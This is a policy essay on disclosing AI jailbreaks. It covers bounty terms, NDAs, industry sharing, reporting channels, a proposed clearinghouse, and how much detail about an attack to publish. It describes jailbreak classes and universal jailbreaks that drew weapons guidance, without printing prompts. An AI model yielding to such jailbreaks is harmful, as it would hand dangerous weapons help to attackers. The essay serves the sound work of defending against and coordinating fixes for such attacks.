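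Anthropic placed Amazon's technique inside this margin, which suits the vulnerabilities it exposed better than it suits the exploit demonstration.

A developer can quickly block a wider range of requests, but it takes longer to work out which ones it can safely allow again. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier, with advice from inside and outside experts. The company then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests.

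In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now get help from Fable 5 with lab results and school biology, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic didn't publish how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed, so the published results don't show whether it was as safe as the old one.

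### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly

When Google launched a reward programme for vulnerabilities in its AI products, it said that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek. These issues include jailbreaks, prompt injections and problems with a model's alignment. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples.

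The experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave when the attack has a recognisable form and the developer has a separate classifier to retrain. Sangfor's experience suggests that a company can do this in a day on a working product. But a "class" in this research means attacks that resemble the examples, and an attacker may still get the same dangerous answer with a very different attack.

Google's description fits some of the other work better. Training a model to refuse reliably without a classifier could well take years, and even Anthropic's narrower task of deciding which biology questions to allow took weeks and several kinds of expertise. But a developer can block a known technique while the longer work continues, so the need for lasting improvements is a poor reason to delay a temporary fix.

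It is hard to tell how quickly the largest developers fix jailbreaks. Eighteen days after the export-control directive, Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5, but it had spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to findings from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act. The two want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes, which would also help settle how long researchers should wait before they publish.

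FAR.AI's tests suggest that some developers could improve their safeguards without inventing anything new. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it cost to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for less than $300. This gap suggests that useful defences have not spread to every company, and FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its release, however, so withstanding these tests doesn't mean that a model is secure.

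### Sharing jailbreaks between developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a developer that learns of one can help its competitors by sharing it. If a few dozen examples are enough to train a classifier, the developer may need to share only those, and a competitor can test them on its own model and generate the rest of the training data.

Companies share information about attacks mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body that also published the jailbreak rating scale. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all FMF members signed in March 2025 on sharing information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, as well as threats from attackers and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement focuses on serious risks to public safety and national security, such as CBRN weapons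 and advanced cyberattacks. Before the agreement, the FMF had helped alert researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

Sharing is voluntary, and the original agreement was open only to members. Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, named six members in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, was not on the list, so it may have missed warnings that the others received. Google was a member, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed FAR.AI's test, so access to other companies' information doesn't ensure that a developer will use it.

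The public knows little about how members use the channel. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many jailbreaks they had shared, or describe a case in which a warning from one company led to a fix at another. The Forum keeps the exchanges confidential, partly to protect intellectual property, but it could publish totals without revealing techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for information on how much members use the channel.

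Companies may have legal reasons not to share information about attacks. In an issue brief in May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer rules and protections to encourage responsible sharing. It had also said in February that it planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the forum. That could widen the group of companies that share information, but each company could still choose not to disclose an embarrassing jailbreak.

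Another group proposed a broader exchange in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the alliance behind it has more than 120 member organisations. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange could publish reusable tests and detection rules. The proposal mainly targets AI agents that do something harmful by themselves, which may not involve a jailbreak. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that "there's no patch to issue" when a model uses access it should not have had.

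## Reporting a jailbreak from outside the company

Sometimes the first person to discover a jailbreak is a researcher who doesn't work for any AI developer. Suppose this researcher has found a universal jailbreak that gets several companies' models to give detailed help with weapons. The researcher has to work out which companies will accept a report, what they require people to sign, and who else may hear about the jailbreak before a fix is ready.

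### Where to send it

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, mainly universal ones that get a model to answer dangerous biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. In the earlier round, the jailbreak had to be a single prompt that worked in a new chat, got answers to all five biology questions and did not trigger moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

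Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also requires an application and an NDA, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to Anthropic's latest model, with its classifiers running, and a set of harmful biology questions to try on it. They can submit reports at any time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering CBRN weapons, but the published terms mention only biology. A truly universal jailbreak should still qualify because it would also work on the biology questions, but one that works only on questions about chemical weapons may not.

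A researcher unwilling to sign an NDA has fewer options. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can apply to, but it excludes jailbreaks. It accepts, for example, attacks in which hidden text hijacks another user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 also excluded jailbreaks, but gave an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to send a CBRN jailbreak. Anthropic promised to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three working days, but did not say whether this applied to jailbreaks. After Claude Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model.

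Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. They tried the reporting options in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but Google sends no acknowledgement. A user can also fill in a legal form explaining why the answer was unlawful, though Google warns that it may take no action. Neither option has a place to describe the jailbreak, so Google would see one harmful answer without learning how to reproduce others.

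SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. His report included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have read the report and fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but a researcher who isn't told can't know whether it is safe to publish.

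The main options in mid-2026 were these:

| Company | Where a jailbreak can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | Application and NDA; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic | Private biology bounty | Application and NDA; up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic | Cyber programme for Fable 5 | Open to anyone, no NDA, no payment |
| Anthropic | Email address for other jailbreaks | Open to anyone; no reward offered |
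| Google | Feedback button or legal form | Open to users; no promise of action |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Open to anyone; Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |

### What other AI companies accept

Smaller AI companies often have no public channel for reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 companies from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, 40% paid for reports, and 16% accepted them without paying. Most of the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

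Jailbreaks were among the problems that companies most often refused to consider. Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. By contrast, nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, accepted reports of it. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted those reports too.

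Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense if a bounty is meant to protect customers from one another, since jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't give someone access to anyone else's account. But it leaves out the people whom that person might harm with the answer. OpenAI gave a reason closer to Google's second, saying that problems with models are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". However, developers can often block a known technique.

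Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. They called 46 companies "proactive" because their policies explained what to do with an AI vulnerability. Nine of these encouraged such reports and provided examples or testing guides, 29 added AI to their existing rules, and eight, including OpenAI, sent people to a separate channel that offered no reward. The 115 "silent" companies had not updated their policies to deal with AI. The remaining 103 were "restrictive", but only seven explicitly rejected AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel at all.

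These profiles describe a company's approach to AI vulnerabilities in general, so they are a poor guide for someone reporting a jailbreak. Google and Meta were both among the nine most encouraging companies, despite Google's position on jailbreaks.

A study of written policies also can't show what companies do with the reports they receive. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it had fixed one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. SpaceXAI published an address for reports about its models, but Barton-Cooper got no proper answer. Piao and colleagues could not examine private bounties or internal testing, and their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme existed.

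### What the researcher has to sign

Most of the argument about jailbreak bounties concerns their NDAs. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but without express permission they can't discuss the test questions, the classifiers or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may use, share or publish anything they submit, for as long as it likes. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 round were shorter: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

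Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is justified, mainly to prevent a leak before the developer has fixed the jailbreak. Publishing the test questions could also show attackers which biological problems the company worries about most.

The risk that a jailbreak will leak before the company fixes it doesn't explain why researchers must stay silent after the fix. Even then, a slightly different prompt may still work, and the original may work on a competitor's model. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact prompt private, but a much weaker one for hiding the fact that somebody found a jailbreak and the company fixed it.

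Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other company whose models were affected.

The current terms make it risky for bounty participants to warn other companies. OpenAI's NDA covers all findings, and Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant could report the same jailbreak to a second developer. The first developer could pass on the warning through the Frontier Model Forum, but the researcher could not make it do so, and not every developer is a member. A researcher could contact the other companies before joining a bounty, if those companies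 have a suitable contact address.

Some people refuse to sign an NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would accept one just to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment. Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, similarly objected that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but companies can't easily measure this either, because they have no record of people who never apply.

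An NDA that is too strict can lead to the early leaks it is supposed to prevent, because the people it deters may publish their jailbreaks instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post them on X, where attackers can find them before any developer can respond. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

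### Two sets of rules at Anthropic

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks has almost none of these restrictions. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. The main drawbacks are that Anthropic pays nothing and the programme covers only Fable 5.

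Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the US government restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic had a strong incentive to show it took such reports seriously. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the programme when the model became available again.

The cyber programme may have applied Anthropic's existing rules for ordinary software vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, rather than adopting its terms under pressure. Anthropic already had those rules in May, before the dispute. It said that it supported researchers' right to publish and would never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Many security researchers would have expected similar terms for jailbreaks, because coordinated disclosure is normal in their field.

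Anthropic also has a stronger reason for caution in biology, because a software owner can usually fix a vulnerability that a jailbreak exposes, whereas nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen. This justifies stricter control over a model's answers and the prompts that produced them, but it doesn't obviously justify a lasting ban on saying that a jailbreak existed.

A bounty participant also gets things that the cyber programme doesn't offer, such as free access, test questions and the chance of a large payment, so it is fair for Anthropic to ask for something in return. But a researcher who only wants to report a biology jailbreak has just the email address, with no clear rules about what they may publish later. For vulnerabilities in general, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation. Its policy sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation, but refers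 people to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

### Telling every company affected

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may have to report it several times. Many researchers tell only one developer or don't report at all, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Many chatbots also run on another company's model, so the researcher may not know which company can fix the problem.

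Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and AI incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know the systems existed. Those who did often couldn't tell what would happen to their report, or whether they could stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

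The organisations also disagreed about what people should report. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, while others wanted incidents that had already harmed someone. Google listed four types of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme.

Differences between the forms created more work. The form from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. A short form is easier to complete, but it may leave out details the developer needs to reproduce the problem. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it through Anthropic's website or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left people to add details like these in an open text box.

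Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared the reports they received with competitors. Researchers can't see whether a company has passed on their report through the Frontier Model Forum. The fifth problem was a lack of advice about child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is a crime in some countries, so a researcher who saves a screenshot as evidence may break the law.

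FLARE-AI is the group's attempt to solve these problems with a single form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a researcher can fill in as many as 30.

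The researcher then identifies the affected models, and the software suggests developers, security organisations and incident databases to send the report to. The researcher chooses among them. FLARE-AI is designed to send every recipient the same report, by email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system. The report uses a standard machine-readable format, so a company can sort it automatically. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

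*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, released on 1 July, as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produces the report and a list of recipients, but the researcher has to send it. This could still save time, because Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues do not say which organisations already receive them.

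Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting flaws they had already found. The developers used their comments to remove confusing terms and add missing options, which helped make the form easier to use. These trials don't show whether more people will report jailbreaks or whether companies will fix them sooner, and Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research.

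Sending a report of a serious jailbreak to many places also has risks. Some possible recipients are public databases, so a careless choice could expose a working prompt. A researcher who has signed a bounty NDA may not be allowed to send the report to anyone else.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbour

To find out how serious a jailbreak is, a researcher has to ask for harmful answers many times, which breaks the developer's usage rules. The researcher's account may look much like an attacker's in the logs, and the developer may ban it. A ban would make it harder for the researcher to check whether a later fix worked. Anthropic reduces this risk for its bounty participants by giving them separate access for authorised testing.

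Other researchers have to rely on a company's promise of safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. But many of the policies that mention AI exclude jailbreaks, and the safe harbour may not cover research that the policy excludes.

In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promised not to take legal action against people who researched and disclosed vulnerabilities in good faith and followed its rules. But it classed jailbreaks as outside the bounty's scope and kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. It said nothing about keeping the researcher's account open. No company can promise that a prosecutor or another company won't take action.

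The law offers some separate protection, though lawmakers did not write it with jailbreaks in mind. American copyright law restricts bypassing technical locks on protected works but exempts good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, notes that the exemption is temporary. Supporters had until 24 August to request its renewal for 2027 to 2030. Latvia was also consulting in August on a safe harbour for researchers. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot can't safely assume that either measure would protect them.

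Legal uncertainty probably matters most to people working alone, because a large organisation can pay a lawyer to read the terms and negotiate with the developer. Yet Gleave says that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, has trouble getting companies to agree on how serious a finding is. An independent researcher may decide that reporting is not worth the risk, particularly if nobody has promised to respond.

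### Why a company might not want a record

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. If a chatbot helps someone commit a serious crime, the victims might sue its developer for negligence. An earlier written report of the same jailbreak could help them prove that the developer knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting the risks of their models.

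There is fairly strong evidence that developers worry about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. But this doesn't show that developers ignore reports to avoid liability. SpaceXAI may have left Barton-Cooper's email unanswered for that reason, but an overworked safety team or a badly managed inbox would explain it just as well.

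Staying silent about a report may not protect a company legally. The researcher keeps a copy, and an automatic reply is evidence that the message arrived. In court, a company that ignored a detailed warning could look worse than one that investigated it and tried to fix the problem. Companies probably have a stronger incentive to avoid writing optional records, such as an internal analysis of how dangerous the jailbreak is or a list of similar ones. Without those records, engineers would find it harder to fix the problem well.

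Governments could change this incentive by giving companies a safe harbour too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one based on existing rules in other areas. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could receive a reduced penalty or none. The safe harbour could exclude serious cases and those involving bad faith. It would need some changes to work for jailbreaks, because an outsider often finds the problem before the company does. It would also have to deal with private lawsuits, since a lower government fine would not stop victims from suing.

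### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. They model it on CERT/CC, which does this for software vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had proposed something similar in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), including an independent panel to settle disputes about flaws.

Under the newer proposal, a researcher who passed an identity check could send a jailbreak to the clearinghouse at any time of year. Its staff would grade the jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists who could judge whether the model's answers were really dangerous. They would then tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough for the developers to make a reasonable attempt at a fix. The clearinghouse could also store examples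 for developers to use in retraining their classifiers.

After the embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long each company took to fix them. The arrangement would help with several of the researcher's problems, because one report would reach every affected company, no single developer could prevent publication forever, and someone other than the developer would decide whether the finding deserved a reward.

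FAR.AI already does part of this for its own research. Before publishing *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it gave leading developers an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version leaves out details that could help attackers, but governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full text. This suggests an outside group can warn several competitors and still publish its results. Doing so is harder for people without FAR.AI's contacts, and they are the people a clearinghouse would help most.

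Security is a serious objection to a clearinghouse. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse could hardly grade jailbreaks, follow up with developers and share training data without keeping records. Anyone who stole those records could obtain jailbreaks for many companies' models at once.

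The embargo could also cause trouble, because one developer might retrain a classifier within days while another takes months or never replies. Waiting for the slowest company would let it delay publication for everyone, but publishing on a fixed date may expose a jailbreak that still works on one company's model. A deadline would put pressure on slow developers, as CERT/CC's does on software vendors. But because jailbreaks are easy to copy, the clearinghouse might have to release only a general description until everyone had a fix.

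A clearinghouse would also need enough staff to handle the reports. According to *Policy Pulse*, the security company Mandiant used AI agents to find more than 100 critical software vulnerabilities in two days, and human experts then had to check the results. Researchers can automate the search for jailbreaks too. Removing duplicate reports might be fairly easy, but someone with training in biology or chemistry would still have to judge whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

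Others may doubt how independent the organisation would be. Developers would pay for the rewards and help design the grading scale, so they could press for rules that made their own models look safer. Government funding would reduce that problem but might discourage researchers who distrust the government. The identity check could put off people who worry about legal trouble, but without it, the organisation would struggle to give anonymous people access to dangerous material or pay them large rewards.

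Companies would also have to agree to take part, and those that now ignore reports have the least reason to join. Longpre and colleagues note that even willing smaller developers may find it harder to connect their systems to a common reporting network. A bill in the US Congress from Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer would have the standards agency NIST run a central database of AI flaws and write rules for reporting them. A database could show that a company had received a warning, but it would not by itself require the company to fix the jailbreak or let the researcher talk about it.

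## Deciding how much to publish about an attack

Anyone who discloses a jailbreak has to choose how much to reveal. A company or researcher can say only that someone found one. They can also name its class, such as role-play or a request written in code, or explain the method for building such a prompt. They can go further and release the exact prompt, or even the model's harmful answer.

| Level of detail | Main benefit | Main risk |
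|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak exists | Customers and lawmakers can question a company's claims | Attackers learn that a search can succeed |
| Its class | Other developers know what to test | Beginners learn where to start |
| The method | Developers and researchers can reproduce the attack and produce training data | Skilled attackers can write new versions |
| The prompt | Anyone can check whether the attack works | Anyone can use it while it works |
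| The harmful answer | Experts can judge how dangerous it is | Readers get dangerous information without needing a jailbreak |

At the lowest level of disclosure, a company can publish when it received the report, when it fixed the problem and how severe the jailbreak was, without helping attackers much. A customer comparing two chatbots would learn more from those facts than from the prompt used in the attack.

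Naming the class of an attack is usually safe, because the common classes are already public. Inie and colleagues published 35 techniques in 2023, so an experienced jailbreaker learns little from hearing that an attack used role-play. A new class needs more care, since the idea may be the hardest part of the attack to discover.

CNAS considers publishing a prompt to spread an attack more widely than publishing a technique does. That makes sense before a fix, when anyone can copy the prompt. After a fix, the technique may be more dangerous, because the developer has probably trained its classifier on the prompt but may not have covered every variation. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, retraining worked less well against altered versions of an attack.

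The chatbot's harmful answer is the hardest part of an attack to justify publishing. If it contains correct instructions for a weapon, readers will still have them after the developer changes the model. Experts need to read the answer to grade the jailbreak, but the developer can show it to them privately and publish only the grade.

A developer could also give competitors the full prompt privately and tell the public only what type of attack it is. This would protect people from attackers who rely on public sources, but not from criminals who already trade the prompt among themselves.

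### When secrecy improves security

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, should need protection. This idea, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is the classic argument against relying on "security through obscurity".

The principle supports publishing how a chatbot's safeguards work, as Anthropic did when it described the design of its classifiers. It doesn't support publishing working jailbreaks, which are more like keys. Jailbreaks are harder to manage than a cipher's keys, though. People choose a key and can replace it in minutes, but a developer has no list of the phrasings that happen to get past a classifier, and blocking even one may require retraining.

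The legal scholar Peter Swire set the computer experts' slogan against a military one from the Second World War, "loose lips sink ships". To work out when each is right, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considered two effects of disclosure. It can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it. Combining the two effects gives four cases:

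| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing is a good idea in the open source case and a bad one in the military case. It makes little difference in the public domain case, where everyone already has the information. The information sharing case is difficult because defenders need the information but attackers can use it too.

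The same jailbreak can fall under different cases depending on which details are released and when. An old prompt that no longer works on any model is close to the public domain case. A prompt that still works on several companies' models clearly fits the information sharing case. Accurate instructions for a weapon are closer to the military case, since they would help attackers far more than they would help developers improve safeguards.

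Swire also explained why secrecy tends to work less well for computers than for armies. A hidden defence is most effective the first time someone attacks. Hackers can easily attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption over and over, learning a little about the defence each time. People can probe a chatbot in the same way, so a developer can't expect the details of its safeguards to stay secret for long.

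Swire wrote that secrecy greatly helps whoever is conducting surveillance, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). A developer has a similar reason not to publish exactly what its monitoring systems look for. An attacker learns immediately from a refusal that a prompt has failed, but learns much less from monitoring they can't see.

According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can warn them without also telling attackers, and no central authority can make them use a defence. A single chatbot doesn't fit this description, because one company controls its safeguards. The largest AI developers are also few enough for a researcher to contact privately. But many smaller companies sell AI products, and Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of the companies they studied had no public way to report a vulnerability.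 Private warnings would probably miss many of these.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. They thought the answer depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would make the same discovery independently. They argued that the AI debate had borrowed its ideas and conclusions from software security, where disclosing a vulnerability often favours defenders, and they warned against assuming that the same is true of AI research.

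They were writing about AI research in general, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak is closer to a software vulnerability than most AI research, because a specific developer can try to fix it. Other people are also likely to discover simple jailbreaks, as the amateurs in the study by Yu and colleagues did, so withholding these may not prevent their use for long. But defences against jailbreaks are weaker than a good software patch, which is a reason to be more careful about publishing details.

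### What happened when people published software vulnerabilities

Anthropic says the security community has long believed that responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. It acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. Researchers have used records of real vulnerabilities to test parts of the community's belief.

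Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) studied whether disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. They used data from CERT/CC, which gave vendors time to respond before it published, and SecurityFocus, which ran the full-disclosure mailing list Bugtraq. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, they estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also concluded that disclosure speeds up patches.

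Vendors also responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC might communicate better with vendors, or that vendors might value its analysis. A trusted intermediary may therefore speed up a fix without immediate publication, although vendors knew that CERT/CC would eventually publish.

A later study was less favourable to publishing exploits. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. According to their press release, carried by TMCnet (2020), releasing exploit code before a patch was available did not give companies a sense of urgency about fixing the problem.

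Both findings could be right, because Arora and colleagues studied the disclosure of vulnerabilities, while Kenna and Cyentia studied the release of working exploits. A vendor may hurry to fix a weakness once the public knows about it, and an exploit may add little pressure. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a researcher could put pressure on a developer by announcing that one exists, without releasing the prompt. But Kenna and Cyentia studied only vulnerabilities that attackers later exploited, so their sample leaves out any cases in which early publication helped prevent attacks.

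Faster patches would do little good if publication also caused many more attacks. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra investigated this using 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of attack on a company's network. They compared vulnerabilities that finders had disclosed to everyone at once with those they had first reported privately.

Ransbotham and Mitra found that full disclosure of a software vulnerability made attacks start sooner and spread to more firms. The attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), a post for a London School of Economics business blog, they suggested that defenders had responded faster as well. Attackers move on when an attack stops working, so the earlier end probably meant that firms had put countermeasures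 in place sooner.

The full study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities at once. Attackers may have chosen periods when security staff were busy. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slight fall in the total number of attacks. Neither paper found that immediate disclosure increased the total.

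These results don't settle which policy is better, as Ransbotham and Mitra acknowledged. An alert shows that someone may have attempted an attack, but not whether it caused harm. All the firms were clients of one American security provider, so they may have been better protected than most. Finders also chose how to disclose each vulnerability, and may have chosen differently for more dangerous ones.

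### What carries over to chatbots

Publication probably puts pressure on AI developers too, but it is hard to say how much, because a study like the one by Arora and colleagues would need the dates on which developers received each jailbreak report and fixed the problem, and developers rarely publish both. The pressure could also lead to a worse fix, since a developer in a hurry might train its classifier to recognise only the published wording, or block many harmless requests along with the attack.

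The finding that total attacks stayed about the same may not apply to chatbots. Customers don't have to install a patch, so attacks could end even sooner than they do with ordinary software. But if some variations of an attack still work after the fix, attackers have a reason to keep trying, and publication would give more people a starting point for finding those variations.

Many jailbreaks work on models from several companies. Software has a similar problem when different products share a flawed component, such as Log4j. A public report can warn every company at once, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, but it reaches attackers at the same time. A private warning to all known developers avoids alerting attackers, but it works only if the developers respond and nobody leaks it.

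Research on new types of attack presents the same dilemma. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a new method for finding jailbreaks, which CNAS said had made jailbreaks easier to discover. Developers can use such research to test their safeguards, but nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to help attackers more. CNAS wants American government agencies to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A publication policy that works while defences are strong may be too risky after a new type of attack appears.

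### One jailbreak over 60 days

An invented example shows how much the quality and speed of a fix can matter. Suppose criminals try a secret jailbreak twice a day, and publishing the full prompt raises this to 15 times a day. Every attempt succeeds until the developer releases a fix. The table gives the number of harmful uses over 60 days, first with a complete fix and then with one that stops 90% of attempts.

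| What happens | Complete fix | 90% fix |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak stays secret and unfixed | 120 | 120 |
| The finder publishes at once; the developer fixes it on day 5 | 75 | 157.5 |
| The finder reports it privately; the developer fixes it on day 10; the finder then publishes | 20 | 95 |
| The finder reports it privately; the developer fixes it on day 10; nobody publishes | 20 | 30 |

Two harmful uses a day for 60 days make 120. Immediate publication leads to 15 a day for the five days before the fix, or 75. A private report leads to two a day for ten days, or 20. If the fix is complete, publishing the prompt afterward adds no harmful uses.

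If the fix stops only 90% of attempts, immediate publication leads to another 82.5 successful attempts on average over the remaining 55 days (55 × 15 × 0.1), for a total of 157.5. That is worse than leaving the jailbreak secret and unfixed. In this example, the fix would have to stop about 95% of attempts for immediate publication to be the better of those two choices.

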